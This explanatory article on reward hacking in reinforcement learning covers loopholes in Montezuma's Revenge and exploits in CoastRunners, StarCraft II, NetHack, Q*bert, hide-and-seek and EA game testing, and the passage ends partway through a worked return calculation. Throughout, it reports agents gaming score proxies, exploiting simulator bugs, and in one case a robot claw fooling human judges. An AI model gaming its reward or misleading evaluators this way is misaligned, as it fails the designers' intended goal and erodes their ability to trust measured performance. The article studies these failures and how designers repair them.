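# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning: loopholes in Montezuma's Revenge and other games, and how reward designers respond

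## What is reward hacking, and how does a game score become a reward?

Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, is behaviour that earns a learning system a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring larger rewards. Designers choose how to calculate the reward, and in video games they have mostly based it on the score. Programs have repeatedly learned to collect points indefinitely without getting any further in the game.

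Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game that researchers run in its Atari 2600 version, has several loopholes of this sort. Its simple rules and few rewards also make it a convenient example for learning the vocabulary.

### From the joystick to the return

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. The game's *state* at any moment includes the hero's position, the keys he holds, his enemies' positions and the value of every timer. The agent chooses an *action*, which on an Atari means moving the joystick, pressing the button or both, and the game moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Most policies today are neural networks that receive only the picture on the screen. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, used the standard Atari setup, in which the network receives four successive greyscale images of 84 by 84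 pixels and chooses an action every four frames. The console draws 60 frames a second, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second.

Mathematically the task has four parts. There is a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (here, one play of the game until the last life has gone). Most algorithms give later rewards less weight:

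G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In this sum rₖ is the reward that arrives k decisions from now, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a 1,000-point jewel that the agent reaches after 100 decisions (just under seven seconds) adds 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, to the return. The same jewel 1,000 decisions away, a little over a minute of play, adds less than 0.05. Discounting therefore favours reaching rewards sooner. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained with a discount dropped pointless detours in the play they started from, such as walks into a dead end and back.

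Of these four parts, only the reward function can express the designer's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that runs Atari 2600 games as tests for learning agents. Researchers use the in-game score as the reward, which is convenient because games take little compute to simulate, run faster than real time, and often have scoring that their makers spent years tuning to guide human players. But the score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the *intended goal*, which might be to win a race or to reach a treasure. A human player soon works out what the game is about and treats the points as secondary, while an agent has only the points to guide it.

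### Panama Joe's fortress

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an emperor's fortress, a maze of rooms with ladders, ropes and traps. AtariProtos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hobbyist's page on the Atari 2600 version, describes red, blue and white doors that open only with a key of the right colour. Snakes, spiders and skulls kill Joe on contact unless he carries a sword, which works against only one enemy. A torch lights the dark rooms. Other rooms have lava pits, vanishing platforms, conveyor belts and force fields that require exact timing. The maze ends in a treasure room, where Joe has a few seconds to grab jewels before he falls through the floor into the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the levels are nearly identical from the third onward, so they regard an agent that solves level three as having in effect solved the game.

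The points below come from the rulebook for Parker Brothers' *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984) on the Atari 5200, the ColecoVision and home computers.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Picking up a key | 50 |
| Picking up a sword | 50 |
| Picking up an amulet, which disables enemies for several seconds | 100 |
| Opening a door | 300 |
| Picking up a jewel | 1,000 |
| Killing a skull | 2,000 |
| Killing a spider | 3,000 |
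| Picking up a torch | 3,000 |

The table shows how the scoring is structured, but its values may differ from those in the Atari 2600 version used in experiments. The jewel's value does match the 1,000 points that Ecoffet and colleagues report for each gem in the treasure room.

The scoring list has no entry for entering a new room or finishing a level. Progress brings points only indirectly, because keys, doors and jewels lie along the route. In the treasure room, faster progress can even mean fewer points. According to the same rulebook, a player who lands on a pole there instead of a chain slides straight to the next level and forfeits the remaining jewels.

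### Why the first key is so hard to reach

Researchers took up Montezuma's Revenge because for years their agents could barely score in it. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) divides the difficulty into two problems. An agent must first find a sequence of actions that leads to a reward (the exploration problem), then remember it and adapt it to slightly different situations (the learning problem). The paper concludes that exploration is the harder problem in this game.

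An untrained agent explores by acting at random and hoping to stumble on a reward. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, worked out what this involves in the opening room, where the first reward is a key. Joe has to get down a ladder, get down a rope, get down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of the five feats:

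p(key) = p(ladder 1) × p(rope) × p(ladder 2) × p(skull) × p(ladder 3)

If each feat succeeded one time in ten, for example, all five would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and adding a sixth would make it once in a million. Salimans and Chen put the actual frequency at about one reward in every half a million random steps. If a step means one decision every four frames, that is roughly nine hours of continuous play to get a single key.

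They also studied the problem in a small environment called the blind cliff walk. The agent starts at one end of a row of N states. One of its two actions moves it forward, the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, or about a million for 20 states and a billion for 30. Because each added state roughly doubles that number, more computing power helps very little.

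Researchers call this *sparse reward*. Ecoffet and colleagues reported in 2019 that well-known algorithms that learned from the score alone, some with as many as 22 billion frames of experience, reached at most 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge and never finished the first level. Expert human players averaged 34,900. A standard planning algorithm with direct access to the game emulator scored zero. Pitfall, another Atari game, was even harder, because many actions lose a few points and the rare treasures are far away. Agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start. Ecoffet and colleagues call such a reward deceptive because its feedback leads away from the goal.

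### Bonuses for novelty, and search with saved games

One family of agents still trains a policy but adds a *novelty bonus* to the score, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. No program can count visits to every possible screen, so it has to estimate unfamiliarity. A common method, random network distillation, trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The predictions improve on screens the agent has seen often, so a large error indicates a new one. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from long before it reaches the first key. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the best agents of this type averaged around 11,500 points by 2019. The bonus runs out as places become familiar, and they suspect this holds such agents back. An agent that leaves one promising region for another may later find no bonus left on the path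 to the first. The random actions that lead to discoveries also tend to make it stray from any long, precise route to a place it has already found.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues designed to avoid both problems, first searches without a neural network and then trains a policy. During the search, it keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. The simplest version shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with very few levels of brightness, and treats screens that produce the same image as the same situation. The program repeatedly picks an entry from the archive, restores the emulator to the state saved there (a *reset*), plays at random for up to 100 decisions, and stores any new situation it finds. When it reaches a known situation with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, it replaces the old route with the new one.

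The search yields a recording of button presses, which works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. A second phase turns the recording into a policy, using a method that Salimans and Chen had devised for human demonstrations. The agent starts near the end of the recording and trains until it can match the recorded score from there. The program then moves the starting point back a little and repeats the process until the agent can play from the beginning. In the cliff walk, this reduces the training needed from exponential to quadratic. Ecoffet and colleagues added random disturbances during the second phase so that the policy would cope with variation. Their policies averaged 43,763 points, and 666,474 when the search phase used Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he held instead of shrunken images.

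Go-With-Uncertainty, which Mhammedi and Cohan introduced in 2026, also relies on resets but doesn't use the archive of shrunken images. It runs groups of parallel copies of the game, called particles, and each copy makes short bursts of random moves. When Joe loses a life in one copy, the program overwrites it with the state of the leading copy, the survivor with the most points. If there is a tie, the program picks the copy in the least familiar state, as measured by random network distillation. If every copy in a group fails at once, the program sends each back to an earlier checkpoint. At intervals it moves a whole group to the leading copy's position. The backward method of Salimans and Chen then turns the best runs into policies, which averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Mhammedi and Cohan list 43,791 for Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge and 8,152 for a policy trained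 with the random-network bonus.

That comparison slightly favors search, because resets require a simulator that can save and restore its state, while the policies trained on novelty bonuses had to play from the start in every episode. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their first announcement set off a debate over whether resets are fair. How the searches rank what they find matters more for reward hacking. Go-Explore keeps the higher-scoring of two routes to the same place, and Go-With-Uncertainty ranks by points before novelty, so both programs count a trick that produces points without progress as an improvement.

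### What counts as a hack

Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. "Unintended" alone is too broad, because a hack must combine a high proxy reward with failure at the intended goal. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, played an unconventional move that helped it win a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody had planned the move, but the designers wanted AlphaGo to win, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a success. An agent that falls into a lava pit for a million episodes is not reward hacking either, because its return is low.

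The definition depends on a goal that the reward function may not contain, and people can disagree about what that goal is. Salimans and Chen describe their method as directly optimizing "what we care about — the game score". Taken literally, that standard gives no reason to object to an agent that collects points forever in one room, though someone who wants the agent to explore the fortress would object. Researchers who define reward hacking formally avoid this dispute by writing the intended goal as a second reward function, then checking whether a policy can gain on the proxy reward while losing on the intended one.

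Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two broad categories. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, so behaviour can be valid under the scoring rules but inconsistent with their purpose. Their example is a household robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible and may hide things in the wrong cabinets. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent finds a glitch or omission in the environment that lets it bypass the challenge. Designers usually address the first kind by rewriting the reward, and the second by fixing the bug or making an unstated rule explicit.

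They add that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. The treasure room, where a bug can trap Joe while jewels keep appearing, fits both categories because a programmer could fix the exit or a researcher could reward finished levels instead of jewels. The categories are most useful as a reminder to look for a fix in both the reward and the environment, and much less useful for counting cases.

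Tampering with the reward signal differs from both. An agent tampers when it alters the machinery that computes, stores or delivers the reward, for instance by writing a large number over the score in the emulator's memory. The agent in the treasure room does not tamper, because the game adds 1,000 points for each jewel as programmed and the agent only presses buttons that any player could press. An agent confined to a joystick can ordinarily change the score only by playing. Keeping the reward machinery out of the agent's reach protects against tampering but does not close a loophole inside the game, and a better scoring rule does not help if the agent can overwrite the result.

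## Which loopholes have agents found in Montezuma's Revenge?

Researchers found the loopholes in Montezuma's Revenge by accident, when they were measuring exploration and noticed that some high scores came from odd behaviour. They described this behaviour in a paragraph or an appendix of a paper about something else. They reported how often agents used the loophole in only one case. In the others, they described what the agent did and, usually, what they changed afterwards.

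### The treasure room curse

Joe normally has a few seconds in the treasure room before the game moves him to the next level. One specific sequence of actions prevents the move, and new jewels worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues, whose Go-Explore program triggered the bug during its search, report that it also makes the room impossible to leave. The agent can keep collecting jewels until the episode ends, and 35 are enough to pass the expert human average of 34,900 points.

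Players knew about the bug first, and Ecoffet and colleagues took its name, "treasure room curse", from a list of Easter eggs (hidden features) in Atari games. They described it as little known in 2019, but by 2026 Mhammedi and Cohan were calling it well known, and their evaluation program discarded any game that showed signs of it.

The search found the curse by pressing buttons at random, repeating its previous action 95 per cent of the time. After enough attempts from inside the treasure room, one happened to contain the right sequence. The program favoured higher-scoring routes, so it kept using this one, whose score could keep growing. Ecoffet and colleagues were amused, and suggested that companies could run searches like this to find bugs in games and simulators before releasing them.

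The search ran 100 times, each time for 1.2 billion frames, or about 230 days of play at the console's normal speed. The program finished the first level in 57 runs. In 51 of those, or nearly nine in ten, the highest-scoring route it found exploited the curse. The count covers only the best route from each run, so it doesn't show how much of the search time was spent in the treasure room.

After Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out the cursed routes, all 57 runs still had a route that finished the first level. So in 51 runs, the program had found both a legitimate route to the second level and a cursed one that scored more points.

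The curse probably distorted the published search scores too. The searches averaged 57,439 points, even counting the 43 runs that never finished a level, while the policies trained on the filtered routes averaged 43,763. In other experiments on this game, policies outscored the searches they learned from, by 666,474 to 148,220 for Go-Explore with game-specific knowledge and by 196,312 to 98,249 for Mhammedi and Cohan's method. The 2019 search most likely outscored its own policies because of points from the treasure room.

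### Why knowing the level number helped

The runs with game-specific knowledge were much less prone to the curse. In these runs the program kept track of the level Joe was on, and Ecoffet and colleagues used the level number to decide which saved situations it should explore from next. They multiplied each situation's selection score by

0.1^(highest level reached − level of this situation)

A situation on the highest level reached so far keeps its full score. A situation one level back keeps a tenth of its score, and a situation two levels back keeps a hundredth.

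Suppose the program has saved 1,000 situations on level one and 100 on level two, and that all 1,100 would otherwise be equally likely to be picked. The multiplier gives the two groups equal total weight, which raises the chance of picking a level-two situation from about 9 per cent to 50 per cent. By the time the program reaches level nine, a treasure room on level one has a hundred-millionth of its original score.

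The multiplier neither removes the bug nor forbids its use. Every saved situation keeps some chance of being selected, and Ecoffet and colleagues report only that these runs spent less time exploiting the treasure room. The runs spent the saved time on new levels, each with its own doors, keys and jewels. All 50 runs finished at least seven levels, with an average of 9.1. None of the highest-scoring routes used the bug, so playing normally had earned more points than exploiting it.

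The comparison does not isolate the multiplier's effect, because the two versions also differed in other ways. The better-informed program could tell rooms and positions apart, and it finished the first level after an average of 58 million frames. The simpler one needed 640 million, counting only the runs that succeeded. A program that finishes levels that quickly gains less by staying in any one of them. Ecoffet and colleagues' explanation is still convincing, since the multiplier directly reduces the time spent on old treasure rooms. Someone had to add the multiplier to tell the program that later levels are better than earlier ones, a part of the intended goal that the score leaves out.

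### The middle-room bug

Mhammedi and Cohan found a second loop in 2026, in a game that had been on sale since 1984. They describe it as previously undocumented. It occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull, and works as follows:

1. Joe picks up the key in the first room, which adds points in itself.
2. He carries it to the middle room and gets onto the rope on the right-hand side.
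3. He jumps left, towards the platform where the skull rolls back and forth. When he touches the platform, the key disappears from his possession and the score goes up.
4. He goes back to the first room, where the key reappears after a delay, and starts again.

Joe normally uses up a key to open a door and earns points for it. On the platform, he also loses a key and gains points, but no door opens. This suggests that the game processes the platform as a door, but Mhammedi and Cohan do not identify the cause or say how large the reward is.

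This loop is slower than the curse because each round takes a trip between rooms and a wait for the key. But it is more dangerous to a search because a program can reach it sooner. The treasure room comes at the end of a level, while the middle room comes earlier, so a program can start scoring points with keys there before it has finished the level.

Joe is also free to leave the middle room at any time, but the agent stays because the search favors copies of the game with more points. A copy that has just used a key for points ranks above one that has saved its key for a later door, so many copies soon end up near the same rope. Each round also uses up a key that Joe needs to make progress. Mhammedi and Cohan conclude that the loop traps the agent on one level and stops it from exploring further.

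They treated any copy that used the trick as though Joe had died. Their search scores therefore come from runs in which the trick was blocked, and they do not report how often a search without this rule uses it. Earlier agents may have used it too, but a total score does not show where the points came from, and a researcher would have had to watch the right few seconds of play to notice a key vanishing on a platform.

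### Waiting for the key to come back

The middle-room loop depends on the first room's key reappearing, and researchers have disagreed about whether that is a fault. In the notes published with its code in 2018, OpenAI called it a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the console. In a paper that December, Salimans and Chen called it a feature of the game that they had not known about. Mhammedi and Cohan say it is a feature, not a bug, because certain levels require the first room's key several times, so a player sometimes has to wait for it to reappear before advancing.

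That is a strong argument, because if the emulator had introduced the reappearing key by mistake, those levels would have been impossible to finish on a real Atari. Playing the original cartridge on an original console would show whether the key reappears there too.

Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's highest-scoring policies relied on the reappearing key. The agent moved back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returned, instead of travelling to distant rooms to collect more keys. This sometimes let it finish a level faster. Mhammedi and Cohan credit this behaviour for the especially high scores of their best training runs. Policy scores across their ten runs ranged from 130,501 to 263,111.

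Several details of the training made waiting possible. A policy only has to match the score of the route that the search found, so it can get its keys elsewhere. It also has time to wait, because as long as Joe doesn't lose a life, an attempt can last up to twice the average length of a successful one plus 500 decisions, and 500 decisions alone take about 33 seconds. The discount factor was 0.999, which leaves a reward 1,000 decisions away with 37 per cent of its value. A factor of 0.99 would leave almost nothing, and waiting for a key would hardly be worth learning.

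Mhammedi and Cohan also clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, a common way to keep large rewards from swamping small ones. Under clipping, a key was worth as much as a 1,000-point jewel. This may have made a nearby key more attractive to the agent than it would be under the game's own scoring, but they did not run a comparison without clipping.

### Is waiting a hack?

Whether waiting for the key counts as reward hacking depends on which goal the researcher had in mind, because a hack has to fail at the intended goal. The behavior does fit the popular picture of reward hacking, since the agent gets an excellent score by moving back and forth between two rooms without exploring the rest of the game.

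Waiting is good play if the goal is a high score. It is also good play if the goal is to finish levels, because the agent uses its keys to get through the level, sometimes sooner. It would become a hack if the agent kept collecting keys with no door left to open, but Mhammedi and Cohan do not describe that.

The difficulty comes with a third goal, testing exploration, for which researchers adopted Montezuma's Revenge. A policy that has learned to avoid distant rooms earns a high score partly by exploring less, so anyone who treats 263,111 points as a measure of exploration will overestimate how thoroughly the agent explored the fortress. This weakness in the measurement does not mean that the agent has broken or bypassed the game. Mhammedi and Cohan limit the problem by reporting the search scores separately from the policy scores. Counting rooms visited and levels finished would help further.

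A higher score does not always mean more progress, even when nobody uses a trick. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the human demonstration used to train Salimans and Chen's agent scored 71,500 points without finishing level three. Their own search produced demonstrations that finished level three with only 35,200 to 51,900 points, and these were much better training material. Policies trained on them averaged 666,474 points, while the agent trained on the human demonstration reached 74,500 at best. Later levels are almost copies of level three, so an agent that could finish that level could continue into the next ones.

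Waiting for the key is best described as a shortcut, because it exploits a rule the researchers had not expected but still gets Joe where he is meant to go. The middle-room bug exploits the same rule without helping him progress through the game.

### Faults in the emulator software

The remaining cases involve errors in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which reads the score and reports when an episode is over. Such errors can change the task even if the original game works properly. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes two ALE bugs that affected Montezuma's Revenge.

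The first kept the score from exceeding one million. Judging by the round number, the score counter seems to have six digits and roll over to zero after 999,999. If the software calculates each reward by subtracting the old score from the new one, the agent would lose almost a million points for collecting the jewel that takes Joe past 999,999, so it would have good reason to avoid that jewel.

No agent scored enough for this to matter until 2019, when the best Go-Explore policies averaged 666,474 points over 49.7 levels. That is roughly 13,400 points a level, and at that rate an agent would reach the barrier at about the 75th level. In 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues patched the bug to compare their agents fairly with the human world record of 1.2 million. Their policies trained with game-specific knowledge then averaged 1,731,645 points within the usual limit of 400,000 frames (a little under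 two hours of play), which would have been impossible to record without the patch.

The second bug, in ALE, involved Joe's lives. It affected a version of Go-Explore in which a trained policy has to play its way back to each place where exploration will resume, rather than restoring a saved game. To get around the bug, Ecoffet and colleagues ended the episode at Joe's first death instead of his last, for this version only. With that change, the agent averaged 97,728 points.

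Ending the episode at the first death also prevents an agent from dying on purpose to get back to a room's entrance. When Joe dies, the game puts him back at the exact spot where he entered the room. This doesn't help an agent looking for new places, and in their 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues called it a strict waste of time in Montezuma's Revenge because it returns Joe to a place he has already been. But an agent that has finished at the far end of a room and needs to leave the way it came in could get back faster by walking into a skull than by climbing all the ladders again. If death ends the episode, an agent that does this loses every point it might have earned afterwards.

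A human player can make a mistake, lose a life and carry on, but an agent trained under the stricter rule never gets to practise this.

### Loops, shortcuts and faults

The cases fall into three groups.

| Case | What the agent gets | Does it still advance? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure room curse | 1,000 points for each jewel, without end | No, because Joe can no longer leave | Loop |
| Middle-room bug | Points for a key that opens no door, as often as the key returns | No, although Joe could leave | Loop |
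| Waiting for the first room's key | A key without a long trip | Yes, and sometimes faster | Shortcut |
| Dying to get back to a room's entrance | A faster way back, at the cost of a life | Yes, while lives remain | Shortcut |
| Score barrier at one million | Nothing | Yes, but the score no longer reflects it | Simulator fault |
| ALE bug behind the first-death rule | No known gain | Unclear | Simulator fault |

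Only the two loops are clear cases of reward hacking, because in both the score rises while progress stops. Repetition alone does not make a behaviour reward hacking. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit, one of their agents frequently passed 40 million points after the equivalent of 58 hours of continuous play. It spent almost all of that time on nearly identical levels, but it was playing the game as intended, because it kept finishing levels and the game offers nothing further to reach.

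A loophole's group also affects whether a designer can repair it safely. Simulator faults are the easiest to repair, because correcting a score that stops at a million takes nothing away from the game. The reappearing key is harder, since it makes both a loop and a shortcut possible. Removing it would end the middle-room loop but would also make certain levels impossible to finish. The designer has to make the repair at the skull's platform, where the key disappears, and leave the first room unchanged.

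## What have agents exploited in other games?

As in Montezuma's Revenge, agents have found reward loops in boat races, dungeons and simulated battles. Some exploits relied on a flawed reward and others on a software bug.

Many of the accounts come from Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 stories, 16 of them newly documented. They asked researchers for cases in which an AI system had surprised its makers, and contacted some people directly, including people who had told them a suitable story at a conference. Because they asked only for surprises, the collection shows that experienced teams run into exploits but can't show how often. It also includes exploits that didn't involve game scores. One agent collected novelty bonuses in Pokémon Red by watching animated flowers, and a robot claw fooled its human judges into believing that it had grasped an object.

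### Points for the wrong thing

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

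The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a wide circle, timed to reach the targets just as they came back. Although the boat kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, its scores averaged about 20 per cent higher than those of human players. Circling earned more points than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

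OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as having the agent imitate human players or asking people to rate its play, but did not report trying any of them on CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. Awarding points for targets is a sensible way to lead a boat around a course as long as each target gives points only once. A designer who read the scoring rule without studying the map would have missed the loophole. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the goal, and notes that they made circling the best policy.

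Researchers wrote the reward for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) themselves. This benchmark uses the strategy game StarCraft II to stage battles between two small armies, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. According to *SMAClite* (2023), after every step all the agents receive a shared reward equal to the health and shield points the enemy has just lost.

Agents can exploit the rule against the Protoss, one of the game's races, because Protoss shields recharge. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that recharging begins once a unit has been out of combat for a set time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and attack again. If an enemy has 100 health points and 80 shield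 points, agents are rewarded for 180 points of damage when they kill it outright, but for 420 when they let its shield refill three times first.

The benchmark divides the damage by the enemy army's total health and shields, plus any bonuses, and multiplies by 20. A return should therefore lie between 0 and 20, but *SMAClite* warns that it can go higher because units regenerate. A return above 20 means that the agents have removed some of the same points more than once. This is a warning sign of reward hacking, although a long fight without an exploit could have a similar effect.

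Dharna and colleagues say that the designers patched the shield exploit, but they don't say how. The warning in *SMAClite* suggests that the benchmark still rewarded agents for some regenerated points in 2023. Designers can remove the incentive by not rewarding damage. The sparse-reward setting in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for a win, so agents gain nothing from hitting a recharged shield. But they then have to learn from much rarer rewards.

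Designers face the same choice in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, or "ascend", a player must reach the bottom of the dungeon, retrieve an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Agents ascend so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for ascension alone. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In the NetHack Challenge, a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. Dharna and colleagues don't mention a fix.

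These agents were unlikely to ascend whatever they did, and staying near the surface may have kept them alive longer. The competition is good evidence that a high NetHack score doesn't require much progress towards the amulet, but weaker evidence that the agents passed up progress they could have made.

### Gaps in the software

In Q\*bert, the hero hops around a pyramid of cubes and clears a level by changing their colours. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, rather than standard reinforcement learning, to train neural networks to play the Atari version. Their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play one game, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the next network. It repeated this for ten hours on 400 processors.

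One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes began to blink, but the game did not advance to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports that Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, said it "certainly doesn't look right" and thought the arcade version probably wouldn't behave this way.

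Chrabaszcz and colleagues evaluated the network in 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The best training run averaged 263,242 points, which is about what eight games near a million and 22 poor ones would produce, so hardly any single game would have scored close to the average. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged only 16,673 and 5,137 points, so a method that finds the bug in one run may easily miss it in another.

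Another network found a loop in Q\*bert that didn't depend on the bug. After scoring some points, it stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. Then it jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one, and it started again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let each episode continue after a death so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending the episode at the first death, as Ecoffet and colleagues did in one version of Go-Explore, would have stopped the loop in its first round. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report fixing either exploit.

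In StarCraft II, SMAC's agents also exploited a loophole by running their units out of the area the agents could control. The simulator then handed the units over to the game's own computer player, which fought well enough to raise the reward. Jakob Foerster, who took part in the first experiments, recalled that the team saw rewards rising and assumed the agents were learning to fight. The researchers discovered the loophole when they watched the battles.

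The designers fixed this by changing the boundary so the built-in player could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues note that a penalty for leaving the area was another option, and say they would then have classed the case as a flawed reward. Either fix required someone to watch the agents play, because the reward curve alone had looked like success.

### One repair, then another exploit

Dharna and colleagues place the escape from the controlled area after the patch for recharging shields. That order is uncertain, because Foerster dates the escape to the first experiments, which he says used no shaping reward, and the reward for damage is a shaping reward. In either order, neither fix could have prevented the other exploit, since changing the reward for damage doesn't affect what happens at the boundary, and improving the boundary doesn't stop shields from recharging.

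OpenAI researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. One team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders, who got a head start. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalized agents according to how far they strayed outside it.

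The teams then played for several rounds as the researchers had hoped. Hiders barricaded themselves in rooms with blocks, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers found a flaw in the physics that let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground. A seeker would bring a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' shelter.

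The hiders found a different flaw. The enclosure stopped them from running away, but it also gave them a new way to win. By pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, they could force it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues describe no specific fix for the surfing or the vanishing ramps.

Unlike the reward in CoastRunners, the reward in hide-and-seek matched the aim of the game, since a seeker on a moving box did find the hiders. But the researchers also wanted strategies that a person might try without exploiting faulty physics, and neither the reward nor the simulator enforced this.

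### Studios that want agents to find exploits

Game studios pay people to find exploits before customers do. An agent that doesn't know how a game is supposed to work can help, as Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the publisher Electronic Arts argued in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their test level, one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A scripted agent that followed a prepared map of walkable routes never used this shortcut. A learning agent, which earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, soon walked through the wall.

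Bergdahl and colleagues included five areas where a player gets stuck in a similar level. All five showed up when they plotted where the learning agents ran out of time. Because they had planted these faults, the tests show that agents can find certain known kinds of fault, but not how many they would find in a commercial game.

Five years later, Electronic Arts tried the idea on a development version of its ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control one forward against the game's computer-controlled goalie. The agent used the same kinds of input as a person with a game controller. It could act only once every five frames, and the program smoothed its stick movements to rule out superhuman reactions. It earned rewards for goals, plus shaping rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and taking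 promising shots.

Fuchs and colleagues first trained the agent from scratch 20 times, with different random starting conditions. It learned only two ways to score. In nine runs it learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and in the other 11 it learned a backhand from the right.

Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and a few shots beat this goalie more reliably than the rest. A new random seed changes the network's initial weights and the chance events in the game, but not which shots work best, so more runs mostly rediscover the same two strategies until someone improves the goalie. This may also help explain why people find exploits in other games one at a time. An agent settles on one that earns a high reward, and the others go unnoticed until a fix stops the first from working.

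Fuchs and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the reward instead of the goalie. After each agent finished training, their program recorded its average shot position and most common shot type over 100 goals. The next agent trained from scratch and received no reward for using that type of shot within two metres of that position. These exclusions accumulated with each new agent.

An experiment with 30 agents in succession took 48 hours on one PC. Nineteen of the agents found a strategy that scored at least 10 per cent of the time, the minimum for adding it to the list, but only three of the last 11 did. When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, six strategies turned out to match exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The agents could still use them because the experiment ran on an outdated version of the game.

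Some agents unexpectedly scored without taking a shot. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so at first it failed to exclude these goals. The two-metre rule also missed some shots. One agent shot from two places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the circle around their average position. Later agents could still earn reward for copying those shots.

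The method can't distinguish an exploit from a way of scoring that the designers intended, so someone has to review every strategy it finds. It also can't confirm that a repair has worked. Two experiments with different random starts found overlapping but not identical sets of strategies, so a new run may miss an exploit by chance. Testing the old agent against the new goalie isn't conclusive either, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail even if the weakness remains. A tester has to pick up the controller, imitate the old move and see whether the goalie stops it.

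## Why does a loop pay more than progress, and why do designers miss it?

An agent can collect a loop's reward every time it repeats the loop, but it can often collect the reward for progress only once. Reinforcement learning favors behavior with a higher total return, so a small reward can outweigh a larger one if the agent can collect it often enough.

### A coin and a prize

The game has a coin worth 1 point and a prize worth 10. The coin reappears after the agent takes it, so the agent can collect one every 100 steps (a step is one decision) indefinitely. The prize is 500 steps away, and the game ends when the agent reaches it.

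Let γ be the discount factor and let g = γ¹⁰⁰, the share of its value that a reward keeps after a delay of 100 steps. The first coin is worth g, the next g², and so on:

L = g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying this sum by g gives the same sum without its first term, so gL = L − g. Solving for L gives the value of collecting coins forever:

L = g / (1 − g)

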